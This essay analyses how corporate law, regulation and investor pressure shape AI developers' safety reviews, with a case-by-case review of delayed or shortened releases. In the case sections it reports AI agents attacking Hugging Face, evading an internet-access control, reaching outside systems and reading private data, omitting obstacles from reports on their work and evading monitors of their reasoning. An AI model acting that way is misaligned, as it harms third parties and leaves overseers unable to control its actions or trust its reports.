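Most lawyers think the directors of an ordinary Delaware company must put shareholders' financial interests first. Even on that view, directors may protect customers, employees or the public if they believe doing so will make the company more valuable in the long run, as Weiss explains in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*. An AI developer's board can easily argue this, because a dangerous model can lead to lawsuits, bad publicity and new regulation, any of which might cost more than a late launch.

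Courts rarely check whether such an argument is right. Under the business judgment rule, a judge presumes that directors acted properly if they informed themselves and had no personal conflict of interest. To overcome this presumption, a shareholder must show bad faith, such as deliberate neglect of duty, or a decision so irrational that it wasted the company's money. Suppose a board delays a model by 90 days because testers have found a way around its safeguards, and so gives up $7.9 billion in revenue, the rough estimate for Anthropic. If the directors read the test results and concluded that an accident might cost more, a judge would not reassess the risk.

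Directors can lose in court if they openly disregard shareholders' returns. In *eBay v. Newmark* (2010), the founders of the classified advertising site Craigslist defended a measure against eBay, a minority shareholder, by arguing that it protected the site's community culture. A Delaware judge struck the measure down because they had not tied it to any benefit for shareholders. A director of an ordinary company would take a similar risk if she voted to delay a model purely for humanity's sake and had that reason recorded in the minutes. She could avoid most of that risk by also citing the danger of lawsuits against the company.

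The rule changes when a board has agreed to sell the company for cash. Shareholders then have no long-term interest in the company, so the directors must seek the best price. An ordinary launch delay does not trigger this duty.

Investors in private companies have other reasons not to sue. Weiss points out that venture capitalists want founders to see them as friendly, and that some investors sign promises not to bring certain claims. People who buy listed shares have no such reputation to protect, so since November 2026 Anthropic has had more shareholders who might sue. They would still have to overcome the business judgment rule.

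### The public benefit statute

Directors of a Delaware public benefit corporation can choose caution without a business reason, because the statute requires them to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in its charter. Anthropic's stated public benefit is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly, so that humanity gains from it in the long run. Its directors could therefore openly defend caution as serving that benefit, whereas the founders of Craigslist, as directors of an ordinary for-profit corporation, had to justify their decisions by their value to shareholders.

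Directors satisfy the duty to balance if their decision is informed, free of conflicts and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". This standard is very easy to meet. For example, a safety team might ask for six more weeks because one set of tests was ambiguous. The directors read the results, decide that the model will help medical researchers and that its revenue will pay for more safety work, and approve the launch. A judge might disagree with them, but could hardly find that no sensible person would have made the same choice. The statute clearly allows directors to be cautious, but it is much less clear that it requires them to be.

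Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty. In a private company, the plaintiffs must together own at least 2% of the shares. In a listed company, they need 2% or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less. At Anthropic's listing price of $83, $2 million bought

2,000,000 / 83 ≈ 24,100 shares,

while 2% of the company would have cost about $30 billion. Many funds could meet the lower threshold, which is also far easier to reach than the 10% stake an investor needs to enforce Anthropic's trust. OpenAI is private, so the 2% threshold applies. At a valuation of $1.25 trillion, that is a stake of $25 billion. The OpenAI Foundation and SoftBank own enough, but the foundation would have little reason to sue directors whom it can simply replace.

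Members of the public cannot sue under the statute, even those whose interests the directors are supposed to weigh. If criminals used a model to shut down a hospital, the hospital might sue the developer for negligence under other laws, but it could not sue the directors for giving its interests too little weight when they approved the model's release.

Weiss, relying on the campaign Not For Private Gain, says there has been no reported suit in Delaware to enforce a public benefit corporation's purpose. The campaign calls the obligation "toothless in practice". A shareholder who sued over a rushed safety review would spend his own money mainly to protect other people, and winning might lower the value of his shares. He might also learn of the problem too late, since the statute requires a report to shareholders on the public benefit only once every two years.

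### The duty of oversight

The business judgment rule protects directors who make a decision more than directors who never considered the danger. In 1996 a Delaware judge, William Allen, reviewed a settlement involving Caremark, a health care company that had paid about $250 million after an investigation into payments to doctors who referred patients. He wrote that directors must try in good faith to set up a system that brings them important information. He also thought that a claim that directors had failed to do this might be the hardest kind in company law for a shareholder to win.

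Delaware's Supreme Court adopted Allen's approach in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006). Directors breach what lawyers now call the Caremark duty if they make no effort to create a reporting system, or if they have one and consciously fail to monitor it. Ignoring serious warnings can be evidence of a conscious failure to monitor. In either case, a shareholder who sues must show bad faith. A company's charter can excuse directors from paying damages for carelessness but not for bad faith, so directors who breach this duty risk their own money.

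*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) made such claims look more realistic. Blue Bell Creameries, an American ice cream maker, sold products contaminated with listeria bacteria, and three people died. The company had to recall all its products and lay off more than a third of its staff. Its managers had received reports of contamination for years, but the shareholder who sued alleged that the board had no food safety committee, no regular time to discuss food safety and no rule requiring managers to report on it.

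Blue Bell replied that it followed food regulations and that government inspectors visited its plants. The Supreme Court did not think this was enough and let the suit go ahead. Managers had dealt with the inspectors, and the board itself had apparently made no effort to stay informed about the risk most central to a company that made only ice cream.

In 2021 another Delaware judge, Morgan Zurn, applied the same reasoning to Boeing, two of whose 737 MAX aircraft had crashed, killing 346 people. According to the shareholders, the board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety and did not discuss it regularly. The directors treated the first crash, in October 2018, largely as a public relations problem and left the aircraft in service. The second crash came less than five months later. Zurn allowed the claims against the directors to proceed, both for the lack of a system to monitor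 safety and for their response to the first crash.

Both courts ruled without a trial on what the directors had done, assuming that the shareholders' allegations were true and asking whether they would amount to a breach. The Boeing case settled for $237.5 million. The directors' insurers paid the money to Boeing because shareholders bring these suits on the company's behalf. The passengers' families had to seek compensation separately.

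### How the test would apply to an AI developer

A court would probably first consider how central model safety is to the company's business. Anthropic earns its revenue from its models, much as Blue Bell did from ice cream, and its prospectus warned investors about catastrophic accidents, so its directors could not plausibly treat model safety as a minor technical matter. Alphabet's directors have a somewhat better argument because most of its revenue comes from advertising, but Boeing also had several businesses, and that did not protect its board.

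A claim against directors over careless safety review may be harder to win if the company broke no law. Blue Bell and Boeing both worked under detailed safety regulation. When hackers used SolarWinds software to break into the systems of the company's customers, shareholders brought a Caremark claim against the directors. A Delaware judge accepted that cybersecurity was critical to the company but dismissed the claim in 2022, because the shareholders had not shown that the directors allowed the company to break the law or otherwise acted in bad faith. An AI developer that skipped a voluntary test might be in the same position as SolarWinds, but a claim against its directors would be much stronger if a statute required the test.

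Next, the court would look for a reporting system. OpenAI, Anthropic and Alphabet could each show some effort by pointing to a board committee with some role in overseeing AI risks. Courts do not normally judge how good a reporting system was, so a committee that met four times a year and heard only from executives might be enough to defeat a claim that the board had no system.

Ignored warnings are a more promising basis for a suit. OpenAI's staff had noticed suspicious activity by its agents weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, but did not think the company had to stop the evaluation. If the directors never heard about this, a shareholder would have to challenge the reporting system. If they heard and knowingly did nothing, the claim would resemble the one against Boeing's board. The investigation and the pause in training that followed would help the directors defend themselves. A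 later accident with the same cause would be harder to explain if they had never checked whether staff had fixed the problem.

The shareholder would also have to show that the company itself had been harmed. If a model caused $10 billion of damage to outsiders and the developer paid none of it, the shareholder might recover little on the developer's behalf. SpaceX's Texas rules would keep most shareholders from bringing the case at all.

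Even so, a small chance of personal liability gives directors a reason to put safety on the agenda and ask for written reports. Safety staff who want six more weeks for testing then have a regular way to reach the board. The risk is that lawyers will advise directors to collect paperwork proving they were informed, and nobody will ask whether the tests were any good.

### Attorneys general and misled investors

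A state attorney general can enforce a charity's purpose on behalf of the public. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 *Harvard Law Review* chapter, explains that usually only the directors and the attorney general can sue to enforce the duties of a nonprofit's board. Delaware does not let donors do so. The attorneys general of Delaware and California used this authority to obtain OpenAI's safety commitments in 2025. They have no comparable authority over Anthropic's mission, because Anthropic has never been a charity.

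Public officials have no shares to protect, and they can demand documents that outsiders never see. But they have many other duties and may hesitate to challenge a large local employer. They are also more likely to intervene when a company restructures than when it shortens one safety review.

Investors can sue if a company misled them about safety. The federal rule against securities fraud covers untrue statements of material fact, and omissions that make other statements misleading. It applies to private share sales as well as trading in listed companies. Suppose a developer announced that outside experts had tested a model for eight weeks when they had tested it for only two. If the truth came out after an accident and the shares fell, people who had bought them in the meantime might recover their losses. They would have to prove that the company made the false statement knowingly or recklessly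 and that it caused their losses.

Claims about a prospectus are easier to prove because buyers can hold the company liable for a material falsehood in it without showing intent. Anthropic therefore had good reason to check what it told investors about safety before its November listing. Vague statements, such as a promise to take safety seriously, rarely lead to liability in either kind of case.

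Securities law rewards accurate disclosure, whether or not the company is careful. A developer that announced it had run only two weeks of tests would not have deceived anyone. Fear of securities suits might also persuade a company to publish less about its reviews. But once it publishes a specific claim, its staff have a reason to make sure the claim is true.

### Rules in California, New York and Europe

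Legislators can impose duties that can be enforced without a shareholder lawsuit. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025) requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, how they govern it internally and use outside assessors. A developer that doesn't follow its own framework violates the law. These developers must also publish information about a new model's risks when they release it, and report serious safety incidents to the state.

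The Californian act does not require an outside audit or a board vote, and each company chooses which commitments to put in its framework. The state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. Anthropic took in about $184 million a day in the third quarter of 2026, so the maximum penalty for one violation equals roughly eight minutes of its revenue.

The act's $1 million penalty may matter less than the much larger shareholder suit that a breach could support. If directors knew that executives were ignoring the published framework, they would be tolerating a breach of the law, an element missing from the SolarWinds case.

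New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours. Penalties for repeated violations can reach $3 million. Developers will still decide who approves a release.

The European Union has gone further on internal governance. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, and a code of practice published in 2025 describes how they can comply. Companies that sign the code agree to assign oversight of these risks to a committee of the management body or another suitable independent body. They also agree to use independent outside evaluators unless they cannot find qualified ones or the model is similar to one already shown to be safe.

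OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code. xAI signed only its safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign but is still subject to the act. The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. For Alphabet, the maximum would be about $12 billion based on 2025 revenue, enough to worry a board that considered the American penalties a minor expense.

### The White House accord

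The United States government has chosen a voluntary approach. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Microsoft did not sign. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes how the accord's four layers are supposed to work. A company monitors its models during training and use, and an internal team checks that the monitoring works. An outside auditor or evaluator then tests both, and an independent board committee receives the reports and makes sure staff fix any problems.

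If a company carried out the accord properly, it would improve on several existing arrangements. At Alphabet, for example, it would make one committee clearly responsible for AI safety. Auditors who report to directors could also tell them that a review had been shortened when executives had left this out of their briefing. But the accord does not give the committee the power to halt a release, and at Meta and SpaceX a founder could replace the committee's members.

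Trump called the accord "morally binding". Mondaq's *Trump’s AI Accord* notes that the accord carries no penalties, puts no federal agency in charge and doesn't specify what an auditor must test. The companies have agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards. Until those standards exist, each company can pick its own auditor and largely define what the auditor does.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who audits the AI auditors. She runs a firm that sells this kind of assurance, so she would profit from stricter accreditation, but the question is sensible. American law makes a listed company's audit committee responsible for hiring its financial auditor, and a public body inspects the audit firms. The accord has no equivalent. An evaluator who wants next year's contract may be reluctant to tell a developer that it needs six more weeks of tests.

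The signatories had mainly agreed on deadlines by early December. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that officials met them on 3 December to discuss next steps. The companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They "will aim to" have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance. Some companies already had suitable teams and committees, so the deadlines are most demanding for those that did not.

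The government may also use existing laws. According to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), the Federal Trade Commission is investigating several developers for possible unfair or deceptive practices. Its chairman is also a vice chair of a new federal task force that is considering how existing liability laws apply to AI. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) reports that the task force has 120 days to produce a report, so it would be due around early February 2027. A company that publicly claimed to follow the accord while ignoring it might face a deception case, even though the accord is not enforceable.

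### Why a company may drift from its mission

All these rules rest on the assumption that directors can act if the law gives them a reason. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* is more pessimistic. The term "amoral drift" comes from the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, who used it for the tendency of listed companies to abandon their social aims.

In Hart and Zingales's model, a bidder offers to buy a responsible company and raise its profits by behaving badly. Each small shareholder may dislike this, but knows that his own shares will not decide the outcome, so he takes the money. Directors who fear such a bid start behaving badly before one is made. Hart and Zingales add that directors often believe they have a duty to maximise shareholders' returns. This belief can therefore affect a safety review even if no court would enforce such a duty.

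The chapter argues that OpenAI and Anthropic protected themselves from the wrong people. When the chapter appeared, both were private companies without thousands of small shareholders. They were much more exposed to superstakeholders, a group that includes employees as well as suppliers with equity, such as Microsoft. OpenAI's valuation rose from $29 billion to $80 billion in about a year, so its employees had a lot to lose when the board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023. Altman had said that OpenAI's work would be effectively paralysed if Microsoft cut off access to its servers.

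One remedy would be to give staff more shares if the company met safety targets over three years. The chapter suggests that an outside body like Anthropic's trust judge whether the company had met them, since directors might drift from the mission along with everyone else. But some dangers would appear only long after staff had received the shares. The company could also borrow from investors through debt that would convert into shares if it abandoned its mission, diluting the existing owners. Few investors are likely to lend hundreds of billions of dollars on those terms.

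The chapter bases its account of OpenAI on one crisis and notes that it can only speculate about what happened inside the company. Owning shares does not always make staff reckless, because they would also lose heavily if a dangerous model ruined the company. Zico Kolter also testified that OpenAI did not resist the delays its safety committee requested.

Anthropic's later choices fit the chapter's warning better. If founders and employees can together overrule the company's trust, as Zvi Mowshowitz believes, the group the warning was about now has formal power as well as influence.

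### Are special structures worth their cost?

Weiss doubts that special company structures do much good. He thinks such a structure is worth having only if it improves safety decisions without making it too hard to raise money and hire people. He criticizes the outside guardians who choose directors, the profit caps OpenAI once used, and the public benefit form.

Guardians may lack real power, as OpenAI's directors did in 2023, because the company depends on others for money and computing power. That year, deals involving corporate investors accounted for 89.7% of the capital invested in generative AI startups. These investors often want early access to technology more than a financial return, so they may push for speed.

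Guardians may also make mistakes. Weiss expects founders to understand their technology better than part-time outsiders do. Guardians might block a feature that the founders correctly say is harmless, because they assume the founders are thinking about their shares. Weiss accepts that outsiders do better when the technology is mature or when the main question is its effect on society.

This is a good argument for giving guardians technical staff and access to outside testers, but a weaker one for leaving the decision to founders. A founder who knows the model well may still underestimate a risk that could delay his launch. Two members of OpenAI's safety committee, Kolter and Paul Christiano, are AI researchers, so the gap in knowledge is smaller there than in Weiss's general account.

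His analysis of profit caps is more surprising. Imagine a company worth $100 million with two equal owners. A new safety feature has a 50% chance of raising the company's value to $120 million, by preventing lawsuits, and a 50% chance of lowering it to $90 million, because it costs more than it saves. On average the company gains $5 million, so an owner without a cap expects to gain $2.5 million and supports the feature. The table shows how different caps affect the other owner.

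| Cap on the owner's payout | If the value falls to $90 million | If it rises to $120 million | Change in expected payout |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 million | $5 million | $5 million | None |
| $50 million | $45 million | $50 million | −$2.5 million |
| $500 million | $45 million | $60 million | +$2.5 million |

With a $50 million cap, the owner can lose from the feature but cannot gain, so he has a financial reason to oppose it. Weiss concludes that a cap can make investors less willing to pay for safety.

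The result depends on a feature that might make the company richer. Suppose instead that a longer safety review would certainly reduce the company's value from $100 million to $90 million and would mainly protect outsiders. An owner without a cap would lose $5 million. With a cap of $40 million, he would receive $40 million either way and have no financial reason to object. Caps can therefore help when profit and public safety conflict most, provided they are low enough. OpenAI capped its earliest investors' returns at 100 times their investment, which was probably too high to make them indifferent to a delay.

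The public benefit form may help directors in the boardroom, even though it makes little difference in court. Weiss sees little benefit in it because ordinary directors can already justify caution and courts rarely interfere. He is right about the courts, but a director facing an impatient investor can point to a statute that requires her to consider other people. She also does not have to invent a business reason when her real reason is danger to the public.

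He also describes a tool that could do more than the statute. Since 2024, Delaware has allowed companies to sign contracts that require a shareholder's consent before specified actions. A developer could use one to promise a safety trust that it would not release a model above a set risk threshold without the trust's approval. The trust could then sue if executives released such a model anyway. Courts have not settled how far these contracts can go, and directors might still argue that their wider duties required them to break one. But the trust would have a much clearer right than a shareholder who disliked how the board had balanced competing interests.

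Finally, Weiss warns that unusual structures scare away investors. He expects this to hurt the typical startup, which lacks a famous company's bargaining power, and to deprive society of useful technology, so he opposes making such structures standard for AI companies. The largest developers are in a different position, as Anthropic showed when its listing raised about $105 billion while its trust elected most of the board. Lawmakers could exempt small startups and still require stronger governance at the few companies able to build the most dangerous models.

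## Which safety reviews were cut short or extended, and why

Investors have several ways to hurry a safety review, and the law rarely stops directors from giving in. Showing that investors have actually hurried a review requires evidence of three things about a particular release. First, the developer changed the review, for example by dropping tests or releasing a model without sign-off. Second, an investor's demand or a financial date, such as a funding round, came before the change. Third, statements from the people who made the decision, or documents from the time, link the two.

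An email from a finance chief asking testers to finish before an investor meeting would meet this test. A launch in the same week as a funding round would not, because AI developers launch models and raise money so often that the dates will sometimes coincide.

The main alternative to investor pressure as an explanation is a rival's launch, which might have hurried the developer even if it had no outside investors. Both could have contributed, but showing that requires evidence about the decision itself.

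The test will miss some cases of investor influence, because an executive with investors in mind can set a short deadline without telling anyone why. If a case fails the test, investor influence on the review is unproven but still possible.

A delay doesn't show that a developer can resist investor pressure unless waiting put money at risk when the company needed it. Several of the 2026 delays were pauses in training. These pauses come before there is a finished model to review, but they still postpone the release that investors are waiting for.

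### GPT-4 and GPT-4o

The two best-known cases of haste date from before 2025, and OpenAI has since changed both its testing rules and its safety committee.

In 2022 OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint Deployment Safety Board, which was supposed to review powerful models before either company released them. Late that year, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on some Bing users in India without the board's approval. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, described the episode to the New York Times in June 2024. Microsoft first denied that the tests had used any OpenAI model. It then acknowledged that a small share of users had seen results from an early version of GPT-4, and that the joint board had not reviewed the tests beforehand.

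OpenAI's directors learned of the test by accident. An employee stopped one of them in a corridor after a board meeting and mentioned it, according to Keach Hagey's 2025 account in the Wall Street Journal.

Microsoft skipped a review, and it was also an investor in OpenAI. It invested $1 billion in 2019 and announced a much larger investment in January 2023. But nobody has produced evidence that it used its money to make OpenAI accept the test. Microsoft wanted a better search engine to compete with Google's, and it already had the model. An investor that also distributes a developer's models may therefore be able to bypass a safety review without pressing anyone to shorten it.

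OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024. Two months later, the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed its tests for catastrophic risks into one week to meet a launch date its leaders had already set. Staff received invitations to a launch party before the tests began. One employee told the newspaper, "We basically failed at the process." OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

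Google's developer conference opened the day after the launch, and the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's leaders wanted to launch before it. OpenAI raised $6.6 billion that October, so it had a financial reason to want a successful product in the spring. No witness or document has linked the week of testing to that funding round, and the conference explains the exact date much better.

### Shorter tests and late reports in 2025

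In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers only days to evaluate its newest models, down from months. Testers had spent six months on GPT-4, and one said that some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only after two months. Some testers had less than a week for o3, a new reasoning model.

OpenAI said it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating them, and had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Automation can shorten a review without weakening it if a computer runs the same tests overnight. It helps less with dangers that people find only after weeks of trying unexpected things, as happened with GPT-4. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, also wrote in its report on o3 that it had tested the model in a relatively short time.

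OpenAI announced a funding round of up to $40 billion less than two weeks before the newspaper reported the shorter tests. SoftBank's main condition for the full sum was that OpenAI restructure, and the newspaper's sources blamed competition for the shorter tests. The report is good evidence that review time fell, but not that investors caused it.

Google and xAI drew criticism for publishing safety reports late. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available on 25 March 2025 and published a short safety report 22 days later. Google said that the first release was experimental and that it had already tested the model. xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July and published its report six weeks later, on 20 August. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, said the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities.

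Staff may have finished testing before the launch and written up the results afterwards, so a late report does not prove that the tests were short. But outsiders could not check when testing finished, even though people were already using the models. xAI had raised $10 billion in debt and shares shortly before it released Grok 4, and no document ties the missing report to those investors.

### Launches near financial dates in 2026

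No similar leak about a shortened review appears to have surfaced in 2026, but there is better evidence that investors' opinions mattered when a developer was deciding whether to launch.

Anthropic was considering releasing a new model before its share sale, according to a Reuters report of 19 September carried by The Straits Times, *Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say* (2026). Three sources said the company wanted to counter the momentum OpenAI had gained from GPT-6 Astra. Some investors told Reuters that Astra's success had made them reconsider whether Anthropic still led the market for business customers, while others thought its lead was safe. One source said Anthropic was still evaluating the model's safety as part of the decision. The company declined to comment, and released Claude Opus 5.5 three days after the report.

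Investors' doubts and the plans for a share sale came before the launch, and the sources connect the launch to the rival that had caused those doubts. But there is no sign that Anthropic changed its safety review. If Opus 5.5 was the model in question, Anthropic finished evaluating it within three days of the Reuters report, though the work may have been nearly complete when the report came out.

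The next launch came even closer to the share sale. According to its *Announcements* page, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November and began the roadshow, its presentation of the shares to investors, on 10 November. Anthropic may have scheduled the roadshow around a launch it had planned for months, and no tester has publicly disputed its claim that both models passed rigorous tests.

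OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, two days before Anthropic's shares began trading. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) notes that OpenAI was then raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. OpenAI therefore had reason to impress investors while competing with Anthropic.

*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a post on thezvi, quotes at length from OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which gives some grounds for concern. The model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of whether it behaves as intended, but it was more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting on its work. In some tests, it was also better at evading the monitoring of its written reasoning. OpenAI found that users could get around the model's safeguards more easily, and adjusted which requests the model refuses.

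A longer review might have given OpenAI time to fix these weaknesses. But staff found them before the launch and the company published them, which suggests that the review was at least competent. OpenAI also said it had applied its strongest safeguards yet. Without knowing when testing began and ended, outsiders cannot tell whether the review was hurried.

Faster development may itself create pressure to shorten reviews. METR found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026). A six-week review would take up 23% of the time between releases if a developer released a model every 26 weeks, and 46% if it released one every 13 weeks. The shorter cycle would give managers more reason to shorten the review, even if investors and rivals did nothing new.

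### The limited release of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's longest known delay of a finished model came in the first half of 2026. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports how Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the decision on X in October, in a list of nine choices that he said had made AI safer at a commercial cost. By his account, Anthropic first had Mythos-class models in February but did not release one generally until June, when it had stronger safeguards against their use in cyberattacks. Until then, only a small group of partners working on cyber defence had access.

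Amodei wrote, "We likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead." By October, Anthropic said GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software weaknesses. The delay therefore gave defenders a few months to prepare but could not keep the capability out of circulation for long.

Anthropic kept growing during the delay. Its revenue rose 145% in the second quarter of 2026, or from about $4.7 billion to $11.56 billion, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. The company's most capable model, Mythos, was not on general sale for most of that quarter. Revenue might have grown faster with Mythos on sale, but this growth suggests that the earlier estimate of $7.9 billion for a 90-day delay is too high, because it assumed that all growth would stop.

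Executives made the decision, reportedly with encouragement from Anthropic's trustees. No investor is on record as having pressed for an earlier release, so it is hard to know how much pressure the executives resisted. The general release came in the same month that Anthropic confidentially filed for a stock market listing. The timing could suggest that the filing hurried the release, but it fits Anthropic's stated reason, the new safeguards, equally well.

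In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, a post on his blog thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that the choices on Amodei's list were costly. But he thinks other legitimate considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them, partly for reasons the public cannot see. If the Mythos delay was one of those choices, it is weaker evidence that the company is willing to put safety before revenue.

### OpenAI's pauses and the Astra models

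OpenAI held back work on its models several times after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. On 18 August it announced that it had paused some reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks. This training was meant to prepare its latest models for release. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August.

OpenAI also restricted GPT-6 Astra. In August it said it could not rule out that the model met the Critical threshold for cyber capabilities, the highest level in its Preparedness Framework. In September it confirmed that the model did. OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September, but the public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and only a small group of testers can use its full capabilities.

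This restriction seems to have cost OpenAI little. The Straits Times reports that within about two weeks, Astra accounted for roughly 13% of the business spending on AI tracked by the payments company Ramp, compared with 8% for Claude Fable. Most companies don't buy a model to break into computers, so OpenAI could remove the model's most dangerous uses and still sell it. Investors have much less reason to object to this kind of caution than to a delayed launch.

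On 20 September an agent in a training run evaded a control on its internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run and then paused other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. Bloomberg reported in mid-November that training had only recently resumed, so the pause lasted less than eight weeks. By the time of that report, OpenAI had cut off the models' access to the internet.

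OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is the best evidence that a developer can disappoint investors when it needs their money. OpenAI had planned to release the model in October but confirmed on 28 September that it would not, as Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. The model was not good enough at staying within what users had authorised or at telling them what it had done. At the time, OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion from private investors.

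OpenAI gave up less by holding back GPT-6.1 than this suggests. GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old and selling well, so the company already had a strong product to show investors. A second escaped agent during a funding round could have harmed it far more than a missed launch. Sensible investors might also have wanted GPT-6.1 held back, in which case OpenAI did not have to resist them.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra seven weeks after shelving GPT-6.1. One of GPT-6.1's faults was in how it reported on its work. According to the system card, GPT-6.2 Astra was more likely to omit known obstacles from such reports than GPT-6 Astra, the older model already on sale. It may still have been better than GPT-6.1, but OpenAI has not publicly shown that it fixed the fault that justified the delay.

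Nobody has reported that the foundation's Safety and Security Committee ordered any of these pauses or restrictions. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in court in May about two earlier delays, which cannot include any of these events.

### Anthropic's delays before and after its listing

In late August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused some of its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. In its prospectus, published on 26 October, it said it had also delayed pretraining a new model by more than a month. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large amount of data. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026) reports that Anthropic said the delay was to protect its technology and model weights from theft. The weights are the numbers that determine how a model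 works, and anyone who steals them can run the model.

Amodei gave more details on 30 November, 11 days after the shares began trading. Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that the company now required "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time". He said that neither an incident nor a credible fear of one had prompted the decision.

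His denial deserves some scrutiny because the same prospectus disclosed that four Anthropic models had reached outside computer systems during safety tests. One of them gained administrator access and read a person's private data. Anthropic blamed a testing partner's mistake and found no evidence that the models had deliberately tried to escape human oversight. These events probably influenced the company's view of its own security, even if none of them directly caused the delay.

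Anthropic had also already transferred dozens of technical employees to safety and security, and it is now moving more than 100 others, including senior team leaders, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. A hundred people are only about 2% of its 5,300 employees, but many of them came from teams that Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, describes as dedicated to pushing the frontier, so model development is probably losing more than 2% of its staff.

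The delay did not reduce revenue in 2026, because a model that starts pretraining in January takes months to reach customers. It may reduce revenue later. Yeni Şafak reports that more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in one recent quarter came from models less than six months old, so a late model would leave the company selling older models that customers soon stop wanting.

Investors bought $81.3 billion of shares even though the prospectus said that pauses in training could delay revenue and let competitors get ahead. At the Nasdaq opening ceremony, Amodei promised that the company would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe, the Los Angeles Times reports.

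The share price rose 15.9% to $106.45 on the day of the essay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. But the stock was joining MSCI's global indexes that day, so index funds had to buy it regardless of the essay, and careful readers of the prospectus already knew about the delay. The rise is therefore poor evidence that investors welcome caution, though it does make it harder to argue that they punish every delay.

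Anthropic also announced that it was holding back finished models. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, a CNN report published by Scripps News, describes a pause in the general release of new advanced models. The pause seems to cover only some newer models, which are waiting for better filters against misuse. Anthropic still had new products for its first weeks as a public company, because Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 went on sale ten days before the listing.

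The hold on releases affects revenue sooner than the pretraining delay does, and Anthropic now has public shareholders who may object. Amodei announced both decisions. None of these reports mentions a vote by the board, its safety and risk committee, or the trust.

January will be a harder test. Amodei has said he will extend the delay if safety work has not progressed enough, and Anthropic will probably publish its first annual results as a listed company soon afterwards. Another postponement then would be more costly, and the prospectus would not have warned shareholders about it.

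### Meta's Muse

Mark Zuckerberg said in September 2026 that Meta had delayed a Muse model because of safety and security concerns. He was arguing that the industry did not need a general slowdown, and the delay helped him make the case that companies could decide for themselves when to hold back a model.

KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists an incident involving a Muse model among the year's failures. During a cybersecurity test by an outside firm, Irregular, the model gained internet access and broke into another company's systems. Meta blamed a mistake in the test's configuration.

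Investors had little power to stop Zuckerberg, who controls most of Meta's votes and can fund its models from advertising revenue. His decision is therefore very weak evidence of what a chief executive more exposed to investor pressure would do.

### The cases compared

"None" in the table's last column means that no public document or witness connects the change to an investor's demand, though a connection may exist.

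| Case | What changed, and by how much | Who decided | Stated reason or reply | Documented link to investors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 test in India, 2022 | No joint board review beforehand | Microsoft | Denied at first, then acknowledged | Microsoft was an investor, but no demand is documented |
| GPT-4o, 2024 | Tests for catastrophic risks took one week | OpenAI's leaders | OpenAI denied cutting corners | None |
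| o3 and other OpenAI models, 2025 | Testing time fell from months to days | OpenAI | More efficient testing | None |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2025 | Safety report 22 days after release | Google | The release was experimental | None |
| Grok 4, 2025 | Safety report six weeks after release | xAI | An adviser said tests had taken place | None |
| Claude Opus 5.5, September 2026 | No known change | Anthropic | No comment on the timing | Sources described investors' doubts before the share sale |
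| Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, November 2026 | No known change | Anthropic | The models passed rigorous tests | None; roadshow began the next day |
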